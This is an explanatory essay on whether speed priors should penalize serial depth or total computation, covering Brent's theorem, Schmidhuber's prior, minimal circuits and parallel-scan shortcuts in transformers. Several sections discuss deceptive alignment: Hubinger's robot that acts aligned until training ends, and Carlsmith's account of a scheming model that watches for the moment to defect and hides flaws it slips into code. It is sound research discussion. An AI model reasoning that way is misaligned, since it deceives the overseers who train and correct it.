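# Serial Depth and Total Computation as the Cost a Speed Prior Penalizes

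## What are serial depth, total computation and a speed prior?

In machine learning, a speed prior is a preference for solutions that are quick to compute. Training a neural network is a search through a very large set of possible programs, and usually many of them fit the training examples equally well, so something other than the examples determines which one training finds. A speed prior makes programs that take less time to run more likely to be chosen. Some AI safety researchers hope that this would make training less likely to produce a model that behaves well only as a way to achieve a different goal later.

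"Quick" can mean that few operations have to happen one after another, or that few operations happen in total. On a computer that does one operation at a time, there is no reason to distinguish the two. But neural networks run on hardware that does thousands of operations at once, where the two can differ widely.

### Two ways to count

The standard way to distinguish serial depth from total computation is to draw the computation as a graph. Each operation is a node, and an arrow runs from one node to another when the second operation needs the result of the first. *Lecture 2 Notes* (Westrick, 2025) defines two quantities on this graph. The "work" is the number of nodes. This is total computation, and it counts every operation, whether they run one after another or side by side. The "span" is the length of the longest path through the graph. This is serial depth, the longest chain of operations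 in which each must wait for the one before it. Theorists who study circuits, which are networks of simple gates, call the same two quantities size and depth. Circuit size is the number of gates, and circuit depth is the number of gates on the longest path from input to output. Width is the number of operations a network or circuit can perform side by side in one step.

The University of Washington's lecture slides *Parallel Programming* (2009) give the example of adding 6, 4, 16, 10, 16, 14, 2 and 8. One method keeps a running total of 10, 26, 36, 52, 66, 68 and 76. This takes 7 additions, and each needs the previous result, so the serial depth is also 7. Another method adds the numbers in pairs. Four simultaneous additions give 10, 26, 30 and 10, then two more give 36 and 40, and a last one gives 76. This also takes 7 additions, but the serial depth is only 3. Both methods give the same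 answer because addition is associative, meaning that the sum does not depend on how the numbers are grouped.

Adding *n* numbers takes at least *n* − 1 additions, and at least log₂ *n* steps in a row, as Brent pointed out in *The Parallel Evaluation of General Arithmetic Expressions* (1974). The gap in depth between the chain and the tree grows quickly with *n*. For 1,048,576 numbers, the chain has a depth of 1,048,575 and the tree a depth of 20, though both use the same number of additions. A speed prior that counts serial depth would give the tree much more weight, while one that counts total computation would weight the two equally.

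A slight change to the task makes the two measures disagree. Suppose the answer must include every running total, not just the last. The chain already produces them all, so it still needs only 7 additions at depth 7. A naive shallow method builds a separate tree for each total, which reduces the depth to 3 but raises the number of additions to 1 + 2 + … + 7 = 28. With 1,024 inputs, the chain needs 1,023 additions at depth 1,023, while the separate trees need 523,776 additions at depth 10. The separate trees are therefore better by depth, and the chain is better by total operations. Ladner and Fischer published a more efficient shallow method in 1980. It makes one pass up a single tree and one pass back down, reusing the partial sums, and gets every running total in about 2 log₂ *n* steps. This is roughly twice the depth of the separate trees, but it avoids most of their redundant additions.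 Whether a shallow method is wasteful therefore depends on the particular case.

### How the two costs turn into time

Which of these is the running time? That depends on the machine, and Brent proved how. Suppose a computation has *q* operations in total and a serial depth of *t*. Then *p* processors can finish it in time

*t* + (*q* − *t*)/*p*.

The proof starts from the computation's *t* rounds on unlimited processors, where round *i* contains *s*ᵢ operations that don't depend on one another. With only *p* processors, round *i* takes *s*ᵢ/*p* steps, rounded up, which is at most (*s*ᵢ + *p* − 1)/*p*. Adding this up over the *t* rounds gives the formula, since the *s*ᵢ sum to *q*. A rougher version, *q*/*p* + *t*, is easier to remember as total computation divided by the number of processors, plus the depth.

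When *p* is 1, Brent's formula gives a running time of *q*, the total computation. As *p* grows without limit, the second term vanishes and the running time approaches *t*, the serial depth. For any number of processors in between, no schedule can take less time than the larger of *q*/*p* and *t*. Westrick shows that a scheduler which never leaves a processor idle while an operation is ready takes at most twice as long as the best possible schedule.

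The eight numbers show what this means in practice. For the tree on two processors the formula allows 5 steps, and the actual figure is 4. For the chain *q* and *t* are both 7, so it takes 7 steps on any number of processors. The 28 additions of the separate trees need at least 7 steps on four processors, which is no better than the chain manages on one. A shallower method is faster only on a machine wide enough to hold it. (Brent's model also ignores the time it takes to fetch data and to communicate between processors, and real machines charge for both.)

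### Parameters, and how a transformer computes

The number of parameters measures neither serial depth nor total computation, though people often use it as a measure of speed. A network's parameters, or weights, are the numbers that training adjusts. Their count is roughly how much you would have to write down to specify the network, so it is closer to the length of a program's text than to its running time. A short program can loop for a year, and similarly, a network that applies one layer ten times has the parameters of one layer but the depth of ten.

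In a plain network that passes its input straight through from layer to layer, each weight is used in one multiplication per run, so total computation rises with the parameter count. Depth need not rise in proportion. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) works through a tiny network with one input, two hidden layers of four neurons each and one output. A neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the products and applies a simple function to the sum. All the multiplications in a layer can happen at once, so they take one step. Adding four products in a tree takes two steps, and the function takes one more. The paper calculates a depth of 9 for the whole network, which has 24 weights. Doubling each hidden layer to eight neurons more than triples the number of weights, to 80, but the same method of counting gives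 a depth of only 11.

*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul and colleagues, 2025) criticizes research on scaling up models for commonly reporting parameters and computation as one number each, which treats width and depth as interchangeable. In its Sudoku example, solving many easy puzzles may take as much total computation as solving one hard puzzle. Extra processors help with the easy puzzles, where many blanks can be filled in independently, but do little for the hard one, where each blank depends on the others.

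Most of the evidence about what networks prefer concerns transformers, the kind of network behind today's large language models. A transformer takes in text as a row of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and holds a list of numbers for each position in the row. Its layers update those lists. Attention layers move information between positions, and feedforward layers transform each position separately. The layers run in order because each needs the output of the one before it, but within a layer, the positions and neurons are computed in parallel. One run from input to output is called a forward pass, and in a language model it produces one token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe transformers as doing vast parallel computation but only limited serial computation. A model can get around this limit by writing tokens and taking them back in as input, as it does when it writes out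 a chain of thought before its answer.

Training does not change the number of layers. A standard transformer performs roughly the same number of operations on every forward pass over an input of a given length, whatever algorithm it has learned, so its energy use does not show whether that algorithm is quick. Two learned algorithms can still differ in how many layers each needs to compute the answer and how much of the width each uses in those layers.

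### Inductive bias and the hope about deception

An inductive bias is whatever leads a learning method to one solution rather than another when both fit the training data equally well. *How likely is deceptive alignment?* (Hubinger, 2022) gives a simple example, in which a network is trained to tell blue shapes of one form from red shapes of another, then tested with the colours swapped. Sorting by form and sorting by colour both fit the training examples perfectly, but the test shows that the network consistently learns to sort by colour.

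In probability theory, a prior is the weight that each solution gets before any data come in. A simplicity prior gives more weight to solutions with a short description, however long they take to run. Ordinary training seems to have roughly this bias. In *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!*, Colognese points to evidence that it favours the simplest functions that fit the data. A speed prior gives less weight to solutions that take longer to compute. Its formal versions differ in what they penalize.

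A preference for simple programs can conflict with a preference for fast ones. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a program that has to output a path through one long and complicated maze. The program could store the list of turns, which takes a long description but almost no computation. Or it could contain a general procedure for searching mazes, which has a short description but has to search every time it runs. Pressure for speed favours the stored list, even though the search procedure is simpler.

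The same paper introduced the idea of deceptive alignment, in which a model with unintended goals behaves well in training because it expects this to protect or advance those goals. Hubinger and colleagues explain it with a robot on a three-by-three grid. The designers want the robot to go to corner A, but it has learned the goal of reaching corner B in as many episodes as possible. Training can modify the robot after each of the first two of five episodes, but not after that. If the robot goes to B in the first episode, training changes its goal to A, and it reaches B only once. If it goes to A twice and then switches, it reaches B three times. A robot that knows all this therefore achieves its own goal more often by going to A until training ends.

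The robot is imaginary and is assumed to understand its situation completely. During training, it makes the same moves as a robot that wants to reach A. No score based on behaviour can separate the two, so which one training produces depends on inductive bias, meaning what else training favours. In the talk, Hubinger argues that simplicity favours the deceptive model, because almost any long-term goal will do for it and the simplest one is very short to specify. He expects deceptive models to lose only on speed.

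A speed prior would penalize deceptive models for the extra computation they do to work out that they should behave well, and when to stop. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith describes what this reasoning involves. The model has to infer from its long-term goal that it should do well in training now. It also has to check, often and accurately enough, whether it's time to stop behaving well, possibly while its overseers are setting traps for it. If it does damage in the meantime, such as slipping a flaw into code it writes, it has to make sure that nobody finds out. Carlsmith is unsure how much computation all this would take, and notes that the people most worried about deceptive models tend to expect the amount to be small.

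The hope is that penalising computation during training would select against deception, because a deceptively aligned model has to do both the task and the deceptive reasoning, while a model with the intended goal only has to do the task. On this view, training would favour the second model whenever the two performed equally well, and a strong enough penalty would eliminate deceptive reasoning.

Those three sentences don't specify which computation is penalized, and the literature has mostly left this vague. *Risks from Learned Optimization* offers a conjecture, which it calls speculative, that a circuit of minimal depth or minimal size cannot contain an internal search for ways to meet an objective. *Getting up to speed on the speed prior in 2022*, a review of this literature, states a similar conjecture about deception. It lists the number of steps on a Turing machine (an idealised computer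 that does one thing at a time), circuit size and circuit depth as measures that would each work. Hubinger's talk describes speed as how much computation an algorithm takes and, almost immediately afterward, as how long it takes. For experimental evidence, the talk uses the number of parameters as a proxy. The review objects that model size may be the wrong proxy and depth may be a better one.

Two questions remain. The first is why transformers trained on tasks that a person would do step by step often learn parallel shortcuts, which get the same answers in far fewer sequential steps. Training may favour low serial depth, it may favour less total computation, or the shortcuts may only reflect the transformer's small number of layers. The second question is whether, if training does favour low serial depth or less total computation, deceptive reasoning would need more of the one it limits.

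## Which cost do the published speed priors count?

The term "speed prior" comes from a theory about the universe, not from work on neural networks. Jürgen Schmidhuber's *Algorithmic Theories of Everything* (2000) assumes that some program computes the whole history of the universe as a string of zeros and ones. An observer has seen only the beginning of the string, and many programs would print the same beginning but continue differently. To predict what comes next, the observer needs a prior over strings.

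Ray Solomonoff had already proposed a simplicity prior in the 1960s. It gives each string the probability that a universal Turing machine (one that can run any program) prints it when fed coin flips. The flips produce a particular program *p* of |*p*| bits with probability 2^(−|*p*|), so short programs get most of the weight. In a later lecture, Serious Science's *Speed Prior*, Schmidhuber objects that this prior gives high probability to some data that are extremely hard to compute.

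His alternative starts from the postulate that the total prior probability of all strings that take longer than time *t* to compute is inversely proportional to *t*. All the strings that need more than a million steps would together get a thousandth of the probability of those that need more than a thousand. The lecture defends this with the example of files on an ordinary computer, most of which take microseconds to compute, while some take seconds, a few take hours and very few take days. Schmidhuber (2002), in *The Speed Prior*, presented the idea to learning theorists as a new measure of simplicity. A year later, Schmidhuber (2003), in *The New AI*, relaxed the postulate to "at most inversely proportional".

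### FAST, phase by phase

How long a string takes to compute depends on the program, and nobody knows the best program in advance. Schmidhuber dealt with this by running all of them. His procedure, FAST, adapts a search method due to Leonid Levin and works in phases. In phase *i*, every program *p* of at most *i* bits gets

2^(*i* − |*p*|) instructions.

In phase 10, for example, a one-bit program gets 512 instructions, a five-bit program gets 32 and a ten-bit program gets 1. Phase 11 restarts these programs with twice as many instructions each. The repetition wastes little time because each phase takes about twice as long as the one before, so the last phase always accounts for about half of the total.

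Suppose program A has 10 bits and prints a certain string after 1,024 steps, while program B has 15 bits and prints it after 32. A prints the string in the first phase *i* for which 2^(*i* − 10) is at least 1,024, which is phase 20. B prints it in the first phase for which 2^(*i* − 15) is at least 32, which is also phase 20. FAST therefore assigns them the same cost, because B's five extra bits exactly offset its 32-fold advantage in speed.

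The quantity that A and B share is the program's length plus the base-2 logarithm of its running time. Its smallest value over all programs that print the string is the string's Levin complexity, or Kt:

Kt(*x*) = min over *p* of (|*p*| + log₂ *t*(*p*, *x*)),

where *t*(*p*, *x*) is the number of steps that *p* takes to print *x*. If A took 2,048 steps instead of 1,024, its cost would rise from 20 to 21, just as it would if A were one bit longer. Doubling the running time always costs one bit. A program that takes a million times as long as another therefore pays only about 20 bits for it, so the penalty on time is mild in comparison with the penalty on length.

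Schmidhuber's speed prior gives each phase half the weight of the one before, to match its doubled cost:

*S*(*x*) = Σ over *i* of 2^(−*i*) × (Σ over *p* of 2^(−|*p*|)),

where the inner sum covers the programs that print *x* in phase *i*. He also gave a coin-tossing version called GUESS. Toss a coin until it comes up heads, and if that takes *i* tosses, allow 2^*i* steps. Then run the machine, tossing the coin again whenever it asks for another bit of its program, and halve the time allowance at each such request. In Schmidhuber's words, GUESS "makes twice the computation time half as likely".

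### How length and time trade off

The formula for *S* hides how heavily it penalizes length. Filan, Hutter and Leike (2016), in *Loss Bounds and Time Complexity for Speed Priors*, brought this out by rewriting it. A program first succeeds in the phase numbered |*p*| + log₂ *t*, rounded up. There it contributes 2^(−*i*) × 2^(−|*p*|), and it goes on contributing half as much in each later phase, which adds up to twice the first contribution. Substituting for *i* shows that, up to a constant factor, Schmidhuber's prior is

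Σ over *p* of 2^(−2|*p*|) / *t*(*p*, *x*).

Length counts twice, because for a given running time, a longer program first appears in a later phase and is also less likely to come up within that phase. Each extra bit divides a program's weight by four, while doubling its running time only halves it. So although programs A and B appear in the same phase, A, which is shorter and slower, gets 32 times the weight of B.

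Filan and colleagues proposed a variant that follows Kt more directly:

*S*_Kt(*x*) = Σ over *p* of 2^(−|*p*|) / *t*(*p*, *x*).

Here A and B do get equal weight. The variant also satisfies the relaxed postulate. If a string takes longer than *t* to compute, every program that prints it runs for longer than *t*, so every term in its sum is less than 2^(−|*p*|)/*t*. None of these programs is a continuation of another, so the values 2^(−|*p*|) add up to at most 1, and the string's sum is at most 1/*t*.

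Both priors have a second property that Schmidhuber had proved for his own. As a string gets longer, programs much slower than the fastest known one contribute a share of the weight that approaches zero. This holds for very long strings, so it doesn't guarantee that a fast program gets more weight than a slow one on any particular short string.

The rest of the 2016 paper is about prediction. If a program generates a sequence in polynomial time (a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the length), the errors of a predictor based on either prior grow only as the logarithm of the sequence's length. For sequences with real randomness, Filan and colleagues bounded the loss of the Kt variant but left the question open for Schmidhuber's prior. They also showed that neither prior is computable in polynomial time. Their algorithm for Schmidhuber's prior takes exponential time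 and the one for the variant takes doubly exponential time, so nobody could train a network by calculating either prior directly.

### A machine that does one thing at a time

All of these results count the steps of a Turing machine. Schmidhuber's has several tapes and a table of rules. At each step, the machine uses its internal state and the symbols under its reading heads to look up a new state and the next instruction in the table. Every instruction therefore depends on the state that the previous one left. As a graph, a run of *t* instructions is a single chain of *t* nodes, so its serial depth and total computation are both *t*. Because the number in the formulas equals both quantities, no theorem about it can show which of the two a speed prior should count.

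A Turing machine can imitate a parallel algorithm only by doing its operations in turn, so it spends time on every operation. The eight running totals took 7 additions as a chain and 28 as separate trees. Leaving aside the time it takes to move data along the tapes, the trees run four times as long on this machine, even though their depth is less than half the chain's. The longer running time adds two bits to their Kt. Taken literally, Schmidhuber's prior therefore penalizes total computation. This leaves open how to define the prior for a machine that does many things at once.

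A member of a mailing list asked Schmidhuber nearly this question in December 2000. Suppose the computer could duplicate itself, with both copies running in parallel and each able to duplicate again. Whenever a program called for a new bit, one copy could read a 0 and the other a 1. Twenty rounds of this would produce 1,048,576 copies, one for each string of 20 bits. The serial depth would be 20 rounds, but the total number of duplications would be 1,048,575.

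The list member pointed out that a speed prior for this computer would still satisfy the postulate but would lose one of Schmidhuber's main predictions. Schmidhuber had predicted that apparently random events in physics, such as the decay of a neutron, come from a short and fast program whose output only looks random. The prediction depends on patternless strings being slow to compute. FAST needs at least about 2^*n* steps to reach a patternless string of *n* bits, whereas the self-duplicating computer needs only about *n*, because its steps measure depth instead of total computation.

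Schmidhuber (2000) rejected the machine in his reply, writing that his paper assumes nothing more powerful than a general Turing machine. He added that duplicating forever leads to uncountable sets, which we have no evidence of needing. His objection applies to a computer of unlimited width, but not to one with a fixed number of processors, which is the case that matters for neural networks.

Schmidhuber says little else about parallel machines. The paper of 2000 suggests that simple processors, each interacting with a few neighbours, might compute our universe, but these processors are simulated, so a serial machine could still be running them. *The New AI* allows the computer that runs all possible programs to be either a Turing machine or a cellular automaton, a grid of cells that all update at once. The choice can greatly affect the time, because a Turing machine that updates one cell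 per step can need *t*² steps to build a pattern that a one-dimensional cellular automaton builds in *t*, as Wolfram Science illustrates. The automaton has a serial depth of *t*, but it makes on the order of *t*² updates in total. Schmidhuber does not discuss which of these should count as the automaton's time, and *The New AI* defines the speed prior using a Turing machine.

### "Fastest" depends on the machine

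The fastest algorithm for a task can depend on the machine, even among machines that do one thing at a time. A standard example from complexity theory is checking whether a string consists of some number of 0s followed by the same number of 1s.

A machine with two tapes can copy the 0s onto its second tape, then cross off one copied 0 for each 1 it reads. If the 0s and 1s run out together, there are equally many of each. This takes a number of steps proportional to *N*, the number of symbols in the input.

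On a single tape, the same matching method is slow. The machine has to move back and forth between the 0s and the 1s, crossing off one of each per trip, which takes about *N*² steps. A faster method is to check whether the numbers of remaining 0s and 1s are both odd or both even, cross off every other 0 and every other 1, and repeat. If the input has 13 of each, the number remaining goes from 13 to 6 to 3 to 1. The pattern odd, even, odd, odd gives the binary digits of 13 from right to left, so two different numbers would produce different patterns and the machine would detect the mismatch. Each round passes over the whole input, and there are about log₂ *N* rounds, so the time is proportional to *N* log *N*.

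Up to constant factors, the fastest algorithm takes *N* log *N* steps on one tape and *N* steps on two, and it is a different algorithm in each case. A speed prior defined on the two-tape machine favours matching, while one defined on the one-tape machine favours the odd-and-even method. Schmidhuber was aware of this dependence on the machine, and *The New AI* specifies several work tapes to avoid the quadratic slowdowns of one-tape machines. Under Kt, a quadratic slowdown from 2^20 steps to 2^40 adds 20 bits to the penalty. Filan and colleagues assume that their universal machine can imitate any other with at most a polynomial slowdown. This assumption is enough for their theorems, which concern whole classes of sequences, but it doesn't preserve the order of two particular programs.

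### From programs to circuits

Researchers in AI alignment, who study how to make AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, mostly applied the idea to circuits instead of programs. Paul Christiano's *Open question* (2018) is about "daemons", his word for predictors that have their own goals and predict well only because it serves those goals. He suspects that the "fastest way" to solve a problem never involves a daemon. But he then asks whether the *smallest* Boolean circuit that solves a problem can be one.

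A Boolean circuit has no loops, so each gate does one operation per run, and the smallest circuit does the least total computation. Like the chain of running totals, the smallest circuit isn't necessarily the fastest on parallel hardware.

Hubinger took up Christiano's question in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019), which contrasts a bias towards simplicity with a bias towards low "time complexity". Hubinger first conjectures that the fastest program for a task will not be deceptive, then equates the fastest programs with minimal circuits, and finally argues that on some tasks the fastest program would be deceptive.

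In the comments underneath, one commenter argued that, without a preference for simplicity, the fastest solution might be a giant lookup table. Hubinger replied that a minimal circuit differs from the algorithm a speed prior would pick, because the circuit has to be minimal in width as well as depth. The commenter then tried to show that the two coincide by describing a Turing machine that reads the description of a circuit and simulates its gates one by one. Its running time is proportional to the number of gates, so the fastest input is the smallest circuit. This machine isn't universal, since a circuit without loops can't do everything a program can, but the commenter expected a speed prior based on it to be fairly similar to one based on a universal machine.

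The commenter withdrew the argument in a later edit, reasoning that a speed prior that agrees with minimal circuits need not be typical, and that in general "there really should be a difference". The commenter now agreed with Hubinger that the difference is in the cost counted, which is width and depth for minimal circuits but only depth for fastest programs.

The edit gives up too much in one respect. On Schmidhuber's machine, as on the commenter's, width is never free, because every extra operation takes another step. "Fastest" means "least deep" only on hardware that is as wide as the algorithm could want. (Nor is circuit size literally width plus depth. A circuit that is ten gates wide at each of ten steps has 100 gates.)

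A better reason to distinguish programs from circuits is that programs can branch and loop. A program can stop early on an easy input, whereas a circuit evaluates all of its gates every time. A program can also run the same few lines a thousand times, whereas a circuit needs a new set of gates for each round.

Because a circuit has no loops, its size is also tied to the length of its description. In a circuit of 1,000 two-input gates, it takes about 10 bits to identify the source of each input and 4 bits to specify which of the 16 possible operations a gate performs. Each gate therefore takes about 24 bits, and the whole circuit about 24,000. A larger circuit needs more, so a penalty on circuit size is to some extent a simplicity prior as well. Depth limits size much more loosely, since a circuit of two-input gates with a single output and a depth of 20 can have from 20 to 1,048,575 gates.

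### Four measures under one name

In *Musings on the Speed Prior* (2022), Hubinger uses "the speed prior" for a class of priors. The class covers any combination of circuit size and circuit depth, and any combination of Turing machine time and description length. Time can be the maximum over all inputs or the average over a particular distribution of inputs.

Hubinger also explains why description length keeps reappearing in speed priors. Time on a Turing machine cannot define a probability distribution by itself. Adding states that a machine never enters doesn't slow it down, so infinitely many machines tie for any given speed, and they can't all have the same positive probability. The standard remedy is to penalize length too, which raises the question of how much. Circuit size avoids this problem because there are only finitely many circuits of each size. Hubinger attributes this to the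 number of gates being itself a kind of description length. But he sees no particular reason why circuit size should balance speed and simplicity in the right way to prevent deception.

The evidence for or against a speed prior depends partly on how it measures speed. Hubinger discusses double descent, a pattern in which a network's performance on new data gets worse as the network approaches the size at which it can just fit its training data, then improves again as it grows beyond that. If speed is measured by network size, the fastest model that fits the data is at the point where performance on new data is worst. This need not follow if speed is measured by depth, because networks with very different ratios of width to depth perform about equally well. Hubinger concludes that a defender of speed priors can avoid the objection by choosing circuit depth over circuit size and, similarly,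 maximum Turing machine time over average time.

The second half of that conclusion is doubtful. Depth and size are both measured on a single run, and either can then be summarized across many runs by its maximum or its average. The length of a Turing machine's longest run measures total computation just as much as the average length does.

One commenter on the post rejected the double descent argument altogether, arguing that the experiments vary the width of the networks and that networks of the same depth have approximately the same speed. The commenter also called it "pretty nonstandard" to offer circuit size and depth as examples of a speed prior. The commenter assumed that speed means depth, whereas the default measure in the double descent argument is total computation.

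Another commenter proposed counting the time signals take to travel through wires. In three-dimensional space, the amount of circuitry a signal can reach within time *t* grows at most as *t*³. An ideal tree of gates can combine a billion inputs at a depth of 30, but with wire delays included it would take on the order of 1,000 time steps. Such a prior still gives more weight to a shallow circuit than to a slightly smaller deep one, but it also penalizes width.

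### Maximum and average cost

Colognese's *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* compares speed priors based on maximum computation with those based on average computation. Among programs that perform equally well, a "max speed prior" favours the one with the least computation available to it on any input, while an "average-case speed prior" favours the one that uses the least computation on average over a given distribution of inputs.

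Suppose there are ten inputs, nine easy ones that take 10 operations each and a hard one that takes 100. A program that does only the task has a maximum of 100 and an average of 19. Another program spends 50 extra operations on each easy input, planning something its designers would not want. Its maximum is still 100, but its average is 64. The max speed prior penalizes both programs equally, because the planning brings each easy input to only 60 operations, which is below the 100 that the hard input needs. The average-case prior penalizes the second program more, because extra operations on any input raise the average.

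The distinction between maximum and average running time applies only to models whose running time varies. For a standard transformer on inputs of a fixed length, the two are equal unless the model can stop early or loop.

The choice between maximum and average is separate from the choice between depth and total computation, and Colognese deliberately leaves the second open. An average-case prior that counted serial depth would miss extra planning that ran alongside the main task and finished no later. Colognese warns near the end of the post that a penalty on serial computation alone could overlook parallel processes devoted to deception.

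The table lists what each of these proposals counts.

| Proposal | Cost counted | Is description length included? |
|---|---|---|
| Schmidhuber, *S* | Steps of a machine that executes one instruction at a time, so serial depth and total computation are equal | Yes; each extra bit divides the weight by four |
| Filan and colleagues, *S*_Kt | The same | Yes; each extra bit divides the weight by two |
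| Christiano, *Open question* | Circuit size, which is total computation | Implicitly, through the number of gates |
| Hubinger, *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* | Circuit size, under the name of time complexity | Implicitly, through the number of gates |
| Hubinger, *Musings on the Speed Prior* | Circuit size, circuit depth, or maximum or average Turing machine time | Explicitly with Turing machine time, implicitly with circuit size |
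| Colognese, *Deception?! I ain't got time for that!* | Maximum or average computation, without a choice between serial depth and total computation | No; the post sets aside the simplicity bias of ordinary training |

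## Do parallel shortcuts do more or less computation than the step-by-step algorithm?

Most of the parallel shortcuts that researchers have constructed for transformers do more total computation than the step-by-step algorithm, but a few reduce both total computation and serial depth. If the two programs are equally long, a prior that penalizes serial depth always favours the shortcut, while a prior that penalizes total computation favours the step-by-step algorithm whenever the shortcut does more operations.

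Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, studied such shortcuts using semiautomata, machines with finitely many states that move from state to state as they read symbols. A semiautomaton has a set of states *Q*, a set of symbols and a transition rule δ. If the machine is in state *q*ₜ₋₁ and reads the symbol σₜ, its next state is

*q*ₜ = δ(*q*ₜ₋₁, σₜ).

The task is to read *T* symbols and output all *T* states. Each state is defined in terms of the one before it, so the obvious algorithm has a serial depth of *T*. Liu and colleagues call a family of networks a shortcut if it gives the same answers with a depth that grows more slowly than *T*. They are interested only in shortcuts of moderate width, because a wide enough network could memorize the answer to every possible input.

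### Combining swaps without knowing where the ball is

Suppose a ball is under one of five cups, and someone swaps two cups at a time. The state is the ball's position, and each symbol is a swap. Following the ball takes one lookup per swap ("if the ball is at position 1 and the swap is between positions 1 and 2, the ball is now at position 2"), and each lookup depends on the result of the previous one.

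The shortcut combines the swaps before using the ball's position. The table 2 1 3 4 5 represents swapping positions 1 and 2 by listing where a ball at each position ends up. The table for swapping positions 2 and 3 is 1 3 2 4 5. Doing the first swap and then the second gives 3 1 2 4 5, so a ball that started at 1 ends at 3. Each entry of the combined table takes one lookup, so combining the two tables takes five lookups. Combining tables is associative, like addition.

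A parallel scan uses this to get every intermediate result. In the simplest version, published by Hillis and Steele in 1986, each position first combines its table with the one just before it. In later rounds, it combines the result with the one two positions back, then four, then eight, and so on. After ten rounds, each of 1,024 positions has a table for all the swaps up to that position.

Liu and colleagues prove that a transformer can do this for any semiautomaton in log₂ *T* layers, rounded up. In each layer, one attention head fetches the position's own table, another fetches the table the right distance back, and the feedforward part combines the two. Extra positions at the front of the sequence set the starting state, because their tables send every state to it. For five cups and 1,024 swaps, the theorem gives ten layers, with 12 numbers per position and a feedforward width of 30.

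### The cost of 1,024 swaps

Suppose we want the ball's position after each of the 1,024 swaps. The step-by-step algorithm takes 1,024 lookups at a depth of 1,024.

In the simple scan, a round that looks back *d* positions combines 1,024 − *d* pairs of tables. The ten rounds therefore take 1,023 + 1,022 + 1,020 + … + 512 = 9,217 compositions, or 46,085 lookups at five per composition. The five lookups can run in parallel, so each composition counts as one step, and the depth is 10.

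Under Levin complexity (Kt), each doubling of the running time adds one bit. If the two programs are equally long and time means depth, the shortcut's Kt is lower by log₂(1,024/10), or about 6.7 bits. If time means total computation, its Kt is higher by log₂(46,085/1,024), or about 5.5 bits. The choice of measure therefore reverses the ranking, making the shortcut about 102 times as probable as the step-by-step algorithm under a prior that penalizes depth, but only about 1/45 as probable under one that penalizes total computation.

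The programs may not be equally long, though. With only 1,024 swaps, the step-by-step algorithm is about a hundred times deeper than the scan, but if the scan takes 7 more bits to describe, which is less than one typed character, the step-by-step algorithm still scores better when Kt counts depth.

Much of the extra work is avoidable. *Parallel Prefix Sum (Scan) with CUDA* (Harris, Sengupta and Owens, 2007) cites Guy Blelloch's description of running totals as a computation that seems inherently sequential but has an efficient parallel algorithm. The work-efficient scan associated with Blelloch makes two passes, like the method for running totals described earlier. The upward pass combines neighbouring tables into pairs, then pairs into fours, and so on, using 1,023 compositions in 10 steps. The downward pass fills in the missing positions with another 1,013 compositions in 9 steps. The total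 is 10,180 lookups at a depth of 19.

A circuit can also keep the minimum depth while using fewer compositions than the simple scan. In *Parallel Prefix Computation*, Ladner and Fischer constructed circuits with a depth of exactly log₂ *n*, rounded up, and at most 4*n* compositions. They applied these circuits to finite-state machines four decades before researchers asked whether transformers learn them.

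| Method | Lookups | Depth | Kt gain if depth counts | Kt loss if total computation counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | 1,024 | 1,024 | – | – |
| Simple scan | 46,085 | 10 | 6.7 bits | 5.5 bits |
| Ladner and Fischer's minimum-depth circuit | at most 20,480 | 10 | 6.7 bits | at most 4.3 bits |
| Work-efficient scan | 10,180 | 19 | 5.8 bits | 3.3 bits |

The work-efficient scan does at most ten times the work of the step-by-step algorithm, however many swaps there are. Its penalty under total computation therefore stays below 3.4 bits, while its gain under depth increases by almost one bit each time the sequence doubles in length, reaching 14.7 bits at 1,048,576 swaps. The simple scan's penalty grows, but only from 5.5 to 6.6 bits.

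A factor of five in these figures comes from working out what would happen to a ball at each of the five positions. When the starting position is known, the work-efficient scan can carry a single position instead of a whole table on its downward pass, which reduces its total to about 6,100 lookups.

The factor can also be much smaller if the transitions have a compact description. *Dynamical Memory Transformer* (2026) uses a scan for updates of the form *h* → *ah* + *b*. Two such updates in a row are equivalent to the single update *h* → *a*₂*a*₁*h* + (*a*₂*b*₁ + *b*₂). When *h*, *a* and *b* are single numbers, combining two updates takes three operations and applying one takes two. Neither count depends on how many values *h* can have. The implementation only scans within chunks of the sequence and passes the state from chunk to chunk in order. For 1,024 symbols in chunks of 64, the serial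 depth is 16 steps between chunks plus about 6 within them, up to constant factors.

With enough processors, a parallel scan finishes sooner than the step-by-step algorithm despite doing more work. By Brent's formula, the simple scan needs 46 processors to be sure of finishing before the step-by-step algorithm does on one, while the work-efficient scan needs 11.

### Shortcuts with a fixed number of layers

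For some machines, the number of layers doesn't need to grow with the sequence length. Liu and colleagues start with two simple machines that a transformer can simulate in one layer.

The first is a counter that adds up its inputs and keeps only the remainder after division by *n*. With *n* = 2 this is parity, which records whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. The attention layer computes the sum by giving equal weight to all earlier positions, and the feedforward part then finds the remainder. Because the feedforward part stores the remainder for every possible sum, its width is 4*nT* for a sequence of *T* symbols, or 8,192 for the parity of 1,024 symbols. Neurons with a periodic response, such as a sine wave, would not need this width.

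The other is a memory unit, whose state is the last symbol written to it. Blank inputs leave the state unchanged. Attention can find the most recent non-blank input, and a feedforward width of 4|*Q*| is enough to output it.

More complicated machines can be built from these two. For example, a car on a circular track with four places can advance or reverse its direction. The shortcut first finds the direction at each moment, which is the parity of the reversals so far. It then turns each "advance" into +1 or −1 for the current direction, adds these up and takes the remainder after division by 4. If the inputs are advance, advance, reverse, advance, reverse, advance, the moves are +1, +1, −1 and +1, and the car ends at place 2. The shortcut takes a fixed number of layers because each stage handles the whole sequence at once.

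Krohn and Rhodes proved in 1965 that every finite semiautomaton breaks down into a cascade of simple components. Liu and colleagues call a semiautomaton solvable if it needs only counters and memory units as components. The semiautomaton that tracks arbitrary swaps of cups is solvable with four cups but not with five.

For four cups, the bound for solvable groups gives at most 13 layers, however many swaps there are. The scan needs ten layers for 1,024 swaps and 13 for 8,192, so the fixed-depth bound is lower only for longer sequences. The bound on feedforward width is much higher for the fixed-depth method than for the scan, at about 2 million neurons compared with 20 for 1,024 swaps.

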